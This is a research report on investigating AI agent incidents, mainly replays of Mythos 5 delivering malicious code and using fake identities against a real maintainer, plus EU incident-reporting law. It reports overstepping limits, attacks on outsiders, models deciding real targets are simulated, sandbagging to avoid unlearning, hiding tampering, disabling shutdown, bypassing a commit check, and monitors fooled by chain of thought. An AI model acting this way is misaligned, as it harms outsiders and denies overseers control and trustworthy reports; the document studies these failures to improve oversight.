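Anthropic's most encouraging finding in July was that the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. But when researchers restarted the model at that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would stop within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either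 way, the single transcript in which the model stopped was poor evidence that newer models behave better.

The neutral edit to this model's reasoning favoured neither conclusion but still raised the stopping rate from 5.5 to 14 percent. Investigators who compare an edited replay only with an unedited one may therefore attribute an effect to the edit's content when any interruption would have had the same effect.

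The internal research model also had no approved way to give up. When the researchers told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, but a fault in the scaffold prevented it. The lack of a working way to stop seems to have contributed to both cases, and it is probably the easiest cause to fix.

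Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19 percent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. The tools' output can be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Biased reasoning can mislead an investigator's software too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's chain of thought that everything was simulated. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50 percent. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with AI analysts that adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. A search through old transcripts should therefore include a pass in which the reviewing model sees only actions and results.

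### The incident at AISI

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do, and had the developers' safeguards against hacking turned off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Five other models had no incidents in the remaining 44 runs, about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of completing nine runs without an incident, so these results don't rule out a similar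 rate for any one of them.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss under the OECD's definitions, but AISI handled it as an incident from the start.

AISI named several contributing causes. The agent was persistent, and nobody had told it to stay off the internet or leave outsiders alone. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

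### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". If it really believed they were characters in the exercise, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When a run grows too long for the model's input, the scaffold writes a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and prepared nine versions, with 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two. The clarifications included the facts that the maintainer's account predated the exercise and was out of scope, and that an attack would affect real people. Each model then continued from the summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the tool results. The researchers ran 25 replays of each version, for a total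 of 225 per model.

Mythos 5 kept attacking at every level, including in all 25 replays with the full 16 clarifications. Telling the model that the target was a real person did not lower the observed attack rate, though the true rate with all 16 clarifications could be as low as about 89 percent. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays, or 12 percent. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

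In separate branches, the researchers stopped the model and asked it about the situation. From about four clarifications onwards, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Several other models also attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

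This comes close to showing misalignment rather than a mistake. However, the question was put to a different copy of the model from the one that attacked, and it may have prompted a thought that would not otherwise have occurred. Across the models tested, only 11 to 57 percent of the replays that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation between the two, which they call motivated reasoning. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant meant the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Some of that imbalance is expected, because the maintainer was real and a bad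 argument for a true conclusion is harder to notice. Stronger evidence of motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, and used more of them as the attack went on. In 18 of 25 replays, an AI reviewer judged that the new evidence had suggested the maintainer was real.

The original summary described real people as personas and parts of the environment as simulated. In every replay, the researchers replaced those words before adding any clarifications. The replays show that Mythos 5 would continue the attack without the misleading wording. Because none of them kept that wording, they don't measure how much it contributed to the incident.

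### Starting again from the beginning

When a replay starts halfway through an attack, the transcript already contains harmful actions and a plan for more. So both organisations also built new simulations to find out how often models would start an attack themselves.

AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which a model is stuck on a hacking exercise and could attack an outsider to get further. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code.

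| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 never got that far here, yet it often continued the attack in the replays of the real incident. Replays from the middle are therefore useful for comparing conditions but a poor guide to how often an incident would start. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so a low rate here doesn't always mean restraint. Opus 4.8 also reached its input limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

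Anthropic's simulation of a similar exercise gave very different figures. In 150 runs of each model, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These results differ from AISI's partly because Anthropic used a broader definition, which also counted actions such as faking an identity. Its simulator also actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. In both sets of results, Mythos 5 behaved harmfully far more often than its successors, and that comparison is much more reliable than any single percentage. The difference between 31 and 33 percent is too small to rank Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

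Anthropic's simulation also changed an important condition by giving its tasks a stated scope with no solution inside it, whereas the original prompts stated no scope. The simulation is therefore a better test of whether a model crosses a clear boundary than of how it acts when the boundary is ambiguous, as it was in the incidents.

### How much a clean set of replays proves

Suppose a company corrects its agent and then runs it 150 times in a reconstruction of the incident. If the agent still misbehaves in 2 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in all 150 is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. So if the company sees none, rates of up to about 2 percent remain plausible, and an agent that does the job 10,000 times a month could still fail 200 times a month. When no run shows the misbehaviour, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

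The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs at AISI would put the upper limit at 1 percent, but they were 100 scenarios run three times each. If a model always did the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats would add no information and the limit would be 3 percent. Anthropic makes the same point about its own replays, where samples from the same moment in a transcript tend to agree. Using more varied starting points is usually more informative than adding repetitions.

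Test recognition weakens the evidence more. If a model recognises 80 percent of the reconstructions and behaves well in all of those, only 30 of 150 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent remains plausible.

This already makes results harder to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of AISI's scenarios, but newer Claude models raised it far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement is real. Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may decide that nothing it does there matters. In Anthropic's simulations, models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment or the people in it were fake. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of AISI's runs, so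 AISI left it out of its main analysis of the incident.

Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count bad behaviour in simulations as evidence, because models had also claimed that a situation was simulated when it was real, and attacked real people. That seems a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't mean that the rate of bad behaviour in a simulation predicts the rate in real use.

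Replaying an incident requires the model version involved, which Wijk and colleagues did not have at OpenAI. A deployer that uses a hosted model could lose access to that version when the provider replaces it, so a request to preserve the logs should also ask the developer to keep the version available for replays.

### Two accounts of the AISI incident

Anthropic and AISI emphasized different things at first. When AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, Anthropic's statement was about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI wrote that it was not yet certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed AISI's incident and the three that Anthropic had disclosed in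 July to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and failures of operational security. AISI reached a similar view of the model's reasoning in October.

The agreement between the two organisations' findings is useful, but the findings are not fully independent. The organisations shared and discussed them, and both used Claude models to simulate tool results and classify behaviour. AISI used Opus 5 for all its classification, including of the Claude models' behaviour.

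Comparing the incidents shows that the behaviour did not depend on the false statement in Anthropic's prompt that Claude had no internet access. In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude might have behaved differently without that statement. AISI's system prompt did not contain it, and Mythos 5 still attacked an outsider and argued that the target was simulated. In both settings, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. The false statement may still have made matters worse in Anthropic's tests.

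AISI's replays varied what Mythos 5 knew about the maintainer. They did not test whether the lack of a permitted way to solve the task contributed to the incident, although AISI suspected that it did. AISI was responsible for the faulty prompt, so a replay with a corrected prompt would help to separate AISI's contribution from the model's.

### Looking for the cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They could not test this without information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had that information, searched its models' training records for biased reasoning.

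It found mild forms in about 2 to 4 percent of training episodes. In a typical case, the model recognised that an instruction forbade a shortcut, then argued that the automatic checks wouldn't notice. If training had been rewarding such arguments, they should have become more common as training went on. In Mythos 5 they fell from 3.4 percent of episodes early in training to 2.0 percent late on.

A closer match to the incident appeared in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes. In these, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of the episodes involved computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that it was in a simulation, and this may be part of the problem, because a model that trains almost entirely in simulations could learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

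Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it much more usable and there was some weak evidence that the practice made the model lazy. Safety tests had shown only a small difference between the two, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

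To check, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored 4.1. Only a developer can run this kind of counterfactual test of training.

In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that reward cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did. Flawed training tasks are therefore a plausible cause of such behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused it in Mythos 5.

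The experiment with the additional tasks is closer to the incidents, although it measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios rather than how often the model attacked anyone. It also used a broader set of tasks than Anthropic had when it chose between the two versions. If Anthropic still has the version it rejected, replaying the incidents with that version would be the most direct test of whether the choice mattered.

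## Experiments that test investigation methods on staged failures

Anthropic and AISI could measure how often Mythos 5 repeated its behaviour, but nobody knows for certain why the model attacked outsiders. That makes it hard to judge how well the two organisations' methods find the cause. Other researchers practise on failures that they have built themselves or can reproduce at will. Some try to explain why a model misbehaved, while others write software that identifies the step where a run went wrong and score it against a known answer.

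### Ordinary explanations for alarming behaviour

Model forensics means investigating why a model took a particular action, and especially whether the action was a mistake or misalignment. The answer affects which fix will work. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to speed up a slow program, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to avoid monitoring, it may look for a way around the filter.

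In the MATS research programme, Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test, along with a file stating that a model scoring above 50 percent would have the skill removed through "unlearning" instead of being deployed. R1 deliberately scored badly in 60.5 percent of runs. The question of whether the developers wanted a low score kept appearing in its chain of thought, which suggests a reason other than self-preservation. When the researchers reworded the file to make clear that the developers did not want a low score, the rate fell to 4.2 percent. Similar changes reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6 percent to zero, although the researchers trust that result less because they could not read o3's full reasoning.

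One version of the rewording also removed a sentence about deployment, so it could have weakened a motive as well as cleared up confusion. Another version kept the consequences and also worked, so confusion is the better explanation.

Other alarming results have turned out to have ordinary causes too:

- Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers had planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in the ones it received. It looked as though the model was deceiving its user. Anthropic found that it had taken the material for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore.
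- Several models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down while they were solving maths problems, even though their instructions told them not to. They stopped doing so when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems.
- Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to write a prompt that would make another model better at maths. It often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the scaffold made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

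The researchers who studied the Kimi example attributed it to poor judgement, but the evidence for that is weaker than in the other cases. Having to write the note could also deter a model that knew it was cheating and expected someone to read it.

These cases are a good reason to investigate before announcing that a model is working against its developer. They don't show how often the ordinary explanation is right, because researchers chose them to show that it can be. The replays at AISI were evidence against the ordinary explanation, since telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not stop the attack.

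### Reading the reasoning, then changing the environment

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, sets out a protocol for investigating agent behaviour and tests it in six environments where agents behave in concerning ways. Investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about what causes the behaviour. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts, change the environment, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Because nobody knows the true cause, the standard of evidence is agreement among several independent experiments.

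An earlier case from Aditya and Gerson shows how the two steps fit together. A model taking a maths test found a note in which a previous copy of itself admitted to replacing the hard questions with easy ones, so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The model was later asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs.

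R1 often wrote that it was the same model as the note's author and ought to be consistent with it, which suggests a motive other than the obvious one, concern about weapons. If consistency was the motive, R1 should conceal less when somebody else had done the tampering. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee, its concealment rate fell to 7.4 percent, a much larger drop than in any other model tested.

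Aditya and Gerson also checked two simpler explanations. One was that R1 didn't think the form's question covered the note, but R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier copy had tampered with the test just for fun. The other was that R1 trusted a note from itself more than one from an employee, but R1 questioned the two notes in its reasoning at similar rates (12.2 and 16.6 percent). Both checks took little work, and the main result would have been much less convincing without them.

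A counterfactual test can also miss a real cause. In another environment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's biggest client was tracking an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It raised concerns in the email in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers changed the country to Sweden, the rate was 59 percent, so the country seemed to make little difference. But after they removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19 to 3 percent.

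An investigator who had tested only the country would have ruled it out, because removing one contributing cause may appear to have no effect when another can produce the behaviour by itself.

### Kimi and the blocked commit

In the most instructive case in *Model Incrimination*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library. Whenever someone commits a change (saves it to the project's history), the check looks for type errors, such as text where the code expects a number. Kimi then had to add a small marker file and commit it, but the new check blocked the commit because the library already contained many type errors.

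Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by getting the commit through without fixing them. It broke its instructions in 13 percent of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes included arguments that its approach was more proper than the user's.

The investigators wanted to know whether Kimi did this deliberately and, if so, whether it knew that the developer would disapprove. They tested three explanations:

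| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi tends to avoid effort | With fewer errors to fix, it uses the workaround less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| Kimi wrongly believes it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the developer would disapprove | Allowed to choose how much of its work a reviewer sees, it picks a narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work | It did not |

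The first result fits laziness, meaning here only a tendency to choose the option that takes less work. It also fits a model that tried to fix the errors but failed, since a few errors are easier to fix than many. Kimi's remarks about the amount of work make laziness more likely.

The third-person check is useful because a model tends to defend what it has just done. In another of Aditya and Gerson's environments, Kimi K2 Thinking had to work out a secret number from unreliable hints, but in 76.8 percent of runs it read the file that contained the number. When asked afterwards whether this was a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80 percent of the time, but it never did when asked about the same conduct in the third person. In the commit case, the third-person answers suggest that Kimi could tell it was supposed to fix the errors, so a misunderstanding of the task probably doesn't explain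 the workaround.

The investigators concluded that Kimi was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledge that the second finding, which relies on the review test, could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the test, or it may not have understood that a narrow review would hide the workaround. It may also have known that the developer would disapprove but had no tendency to cover things up. Anthropic faced the first problem in its own simulated audits. It chose transcripts in which the model never mentioned being tested, but considers this far from enough to rule out that the model recognised the test.

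A clean result is more reassuring when the test detects a larger share of the models that know. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50 percent probability that Kimi knew. If the test detects only 40 percent of models that know, and never flags one that doesn't, a clean result lowers the probability to about 38 percent (0.6 ÷ 1.6). If it detects 95 percent, the probability falls to about 5 percent.

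The possibility that Kimi knew it was departing from the user's request but hid nothing is the most troublesome, because misalignment does not require concealment. Kimi argued that its approach was more proper than the user's, which suggests that in at least some runs it recognised the user had asked for something else. The review test therefore checked for a worse form of misalignment than the definition requires. "Deliberate shortcut, no sign of concealment" would be a more accurate finding than "no misalignment".

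Investigators could measure how sensitive such a test is by trying it on models with known hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for a benchmark called AuditBench. Each has an implanted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, that it doesn't disclose when asked. But success with these models may not carry over to behaviour that wasn't implanted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. Tools of this kind had clearly helped investigators find implanted behaviours, but these three did not improve predictions of what would change behaviour that had arisen naturally.

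### Whether written reasoning reveals causes

The protocol begins with the chain of thought, which may leave out the real cause. For example, Karvonen and colleagues asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, to pick two television shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

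A reader of the transcript would have had no reason to doubt the model's explanation. However, this is one selected example from a small model, and the researchers don't estimate how often it happens.

They also tested the explanations that models give afterwards. They asked two models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, then gave the answers to other models that had to predict which changes to the prompt would alter it. The explanations didn't help those models make the predictions. The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" is also an explanation given afterwards.

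Another difficulty is establishing when a model made a decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small grid to a goal behind a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. In the median case, the model's choice stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the model also announced its choice in words, the choice had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

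The later part of a chain of thought may largely justify a choice the model has already made, but the text can still affect what the model does. When Okcu and colleagues moved a piece of reasoning from one decision to another, the model's action followed the moved text. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly replaced R1's sentences about its previous copy as it was reasoning, the share of runs in which R1 hid the tampering fell from 46.9 to 33.0 percent.

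The grid is a very simple setting, and R1's rate did not fall to zero. But both experiments suggest that written reasoning can influence what a model does, even though it is an incomplete record of why. In the grid, the model sometimes correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. A correct statement in the transcript therefore does not prove that the model acted on it, as the Mythos 5 replays also showed.

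This evidence supports the protocol's use of the chain of thought as a source of hypotheses. Investigators should also test some explanations the model never mentioned, such as the order of a list, because reading the transcript more carefully will not reveal them.

### Software that finds the decisive step

In Kimi's case, the investigators already knew which action they had to explain. After many failures, most of the work is finding that action. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent, based on GPT-5, that had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, so the agent built the whole site in the wrong place. It saw its first error at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project's history. Across the coding failures in that study, the median decisive error came at step 7 and became visible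 about ten steps later, so an investigator who starts from the first error message will often start after the decisive error.

Automated failure attribution is the attempt to use software to find the decisive error from the transcript. Many of the transcripts come from teams of agents that take turns, so the software has to identify both the agent and the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the usual definition of the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same run with step i corrected. The decisive step is the smallest i for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0, which is step 2 in the website example.

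Most of this research starts from Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 failure logs, of which 126 come from algorithm-generated agent teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. The benchmark's creators reported that their best method identified the agent at fault in 53.5 percent of cases but the step at fault in only 14.2 percent.

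Human experts labeled the failures in Who&When by discussing each log until they agreed, so the labels are expert opinions about what a correction would have changed. Who&When Pro (2026) gets its labels by experiment. Its builders inserted a controlled error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This produced 12,326 failures with known causes.

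Inserting errors is a better way to establish a cause, but the agent might have failed without the inserted error. If an agent fails one run in ten anyway, one harmless insertion in ten would be followed by a failure, so benchmark builders need to repeat runs to be sure that the insertion was the cause. The method also favours failures that a single error can cause, whereas most real incidents have several contributing causes. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses Aegis-Bench, which is a little more realistic because it has 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 failed runs, or about 2.6 per run.

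Many new methods appeared in 2026, but no single score shows which is best, because the studies set different tests:

- *DeFA* (2026) reports exact matches, but also how often an answer falls within one or three steps of the right one. In a 50-step transcript, a random guess has a 2 percent chance of being exactly right and up to a 14 percent chance of being within three steps.
- *BLADE* (2026) reports results without giving the software the correct answer to the original task. It also removes data from the benchmark that would reveal where someone had inserted an error.
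- *ReCast* trains its software on 5,006 runs from Who&When Pro and tests it on another 1,251. The test runs involve different tasks, but their errors come from the same process, so the software could learn to recognise inserted errors instead of natural ones.

*BLADE* comes closest to the conditions of a real investigation, where nobody has the correct answer to consult, and it covers both natural and inserted failures. Small differences between methods on the original Who&When are weak evidence that one is better, because a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way on 184 logs and about 13 points on the 58 Magentic-One logs.

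Even a high benchmark score would only partly indicate how well a method investigates incidents, because the benchmarks define failure as not completing the task, and an agent can complete its task and still do harm. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already obtained the answers they needed, so many of them might not count as failures under this definition.

The software also has to choose a step in the transcript. In the Replit incident, it might have identified the command that deleted the data, but it could not have identified the shared database or the lack of an enforceable freeze, because neither was a step the agent took. *CoLFA* (2026) usefully separates the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on, but then treats whichever agent wrote the chosen step as responsible. In a company, that could direct attention away from the people who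 gave the agent its permissions.

The software is better suited to making a shortlist. An investigator can take the few steps it ranks highest, correct each one in a replay, and see how often the failure still occurs. The investigator can also restart the agent halfway through the transcript and check whether it usually still fails. If it does, the decisive step probably came earlier, and the investigator can try again a quarter of the way through. Halving the range each time would narrow 1,000 steps to one in about ten rounds, although the method can mislead if the agent recovered from one error and later made another.

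### What a company has to save

Investigators can run these experiments only if they can recreate the situation. At a minimum, a company has to save the transcript and a snapshot of the files the agent was working with. A transcript of Kimi's run would show that the check had blocked the commit, but investigators also needed a copy of the library to reduce the number of type errors and see the workaround rate fall. If an agent used live outside services, investigators can have another model simulate the responses, as Anthropic and AISI did.

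Investigators need to save more than files. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis that sorts the evidence from an autonomous agent into context, configuration, execution, exchanges with the model, and scheduling. Scheduling is easy to forget, but it matters because an agent that a timer started at night may have found different files from those investigators see in the morning.

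A company also needs to monitor its agents closely enough to notice suspicious actions, without raising many false alarms. Suppose its agents complete 50,000 runs a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. That makes 50 false alarms a day, and if each takes one investigator two days, the company needs 100 investigators. If the monitor wrongly flags one run in 100,000, one investigator is enough.

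Automation could make it affordable to investigate more alarms. Karvonen and colleagues use an AI investigator that runs 5 to 15 counterfactual tests on an unexpected behaviour, for about $1 to $2 in total. But most of their cases were single answers in ordinary chats. Replaying an agent that has worked for hours with many tools would cost far more, so a company would still have to choose which alarms to investigate fully.

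## Who must investigate under EU and US law

Most companies that have investigated their agents so far did so voluntarily. Several EU and US rules require companies to report serious AI incidents, but fewer require them to find the cause. Those that do may place this duty on a company that has only part of the evidence.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or model and supplies it, or puts the system to use, under its own name. The firm that trains a model and a firm that turns it into a finished agent are therefore each providers. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both the provider and the deployer of that agent.

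### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan and those used as safety components of power grids or lifts. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report a serious incident to the national regulator (the market surveillance authority) of each member state where it occurred. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI.

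An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must submit the report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident. The deadline is 2 to 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, depending on the harm. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

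The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73 sets no deadline for finishing, doesn't require the provider to publish anything, and doesn't define an adequate investigation. A lenient authority might therefore accept one that shows that an agent caused some harm but doesn't show why the agent acted as it did, which is usually much harder.

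The provider must notify the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The literal wording covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so an emergency patch might fall outside it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies the rule more broadly, to software updates, changed settings, disabled monitoring tools and modified logs. A provider that has to patch within the hour can satisfy both readings by first saving a copy of the old version and announcing the patch in an incomplete initial report.

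Under the draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer. This ensures that somebody is responsible for the investigation, but the deployer may have no access to the model or the scaffold. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, but the deployer is not a party to that agreement.

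The draft guidance also excludes incidents caused by wrong and unexpected use. A provider could therefore blame a deployer's vague instruction and decide that it has nothing to report. The provider may be right, but usually only an investigation could show that, and the duty to investigate begins when the provider reports the incident.

### Dates under the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed most of them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The postponed rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

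Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 73 has no systems to cover until December 2027.

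Even then, many agents will be exempt. The rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they start only if the design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, and if this doesn't count as a significant change, nobody may have to investigate the agent's failures.

### The Code of Practice

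A separate duty already applies to developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't explicitly require an investigation. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply.

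Commitment 9 of the Code, summarised in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the developer's first report to cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the response. The developer must also supply a root cause analysis describing the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep its documentation for at least five years.

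| Harm | Latest first report under Article 73 | Latest first report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that also breaks EU law and harms people's shared interests in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
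| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code is more specific than Article 73 about what an investigation has to explain. It also explicitly covers cybersecurity breaches, which include several of the worst agent incidents. But it has no equivalent of Article 73's bar on altering the system. Its root cause analysis centres on the model's outputs, so a developer could describe those thoroughly and say little about a manager who let a test continue after a warning, the main omission from OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

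The Code also covers near misses, which the AI Act never mentions. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. This gives developers a reason to investigate events they don't have to report.

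According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), another commitment in the Code requires signatories to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance on systemic risks, and to give those people adequate resources. A company could meet this requirement without naming anyone to investigate a particular incident.

### First uses in 2026

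OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the AI Act required the intrusion to be reported but may not require the same for future incidents. Other legal experts dispute that the Act applied. Their doubt is understandable because OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of the attack.

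In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis doubts that this was a serious incident under the Act, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the wiki was dormant. OpenAI may have reported it anyway because the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A low threshold for reporting helps investigators. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay", because neither the company nor the Commission has given the date of the report. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before they said anything publicly.

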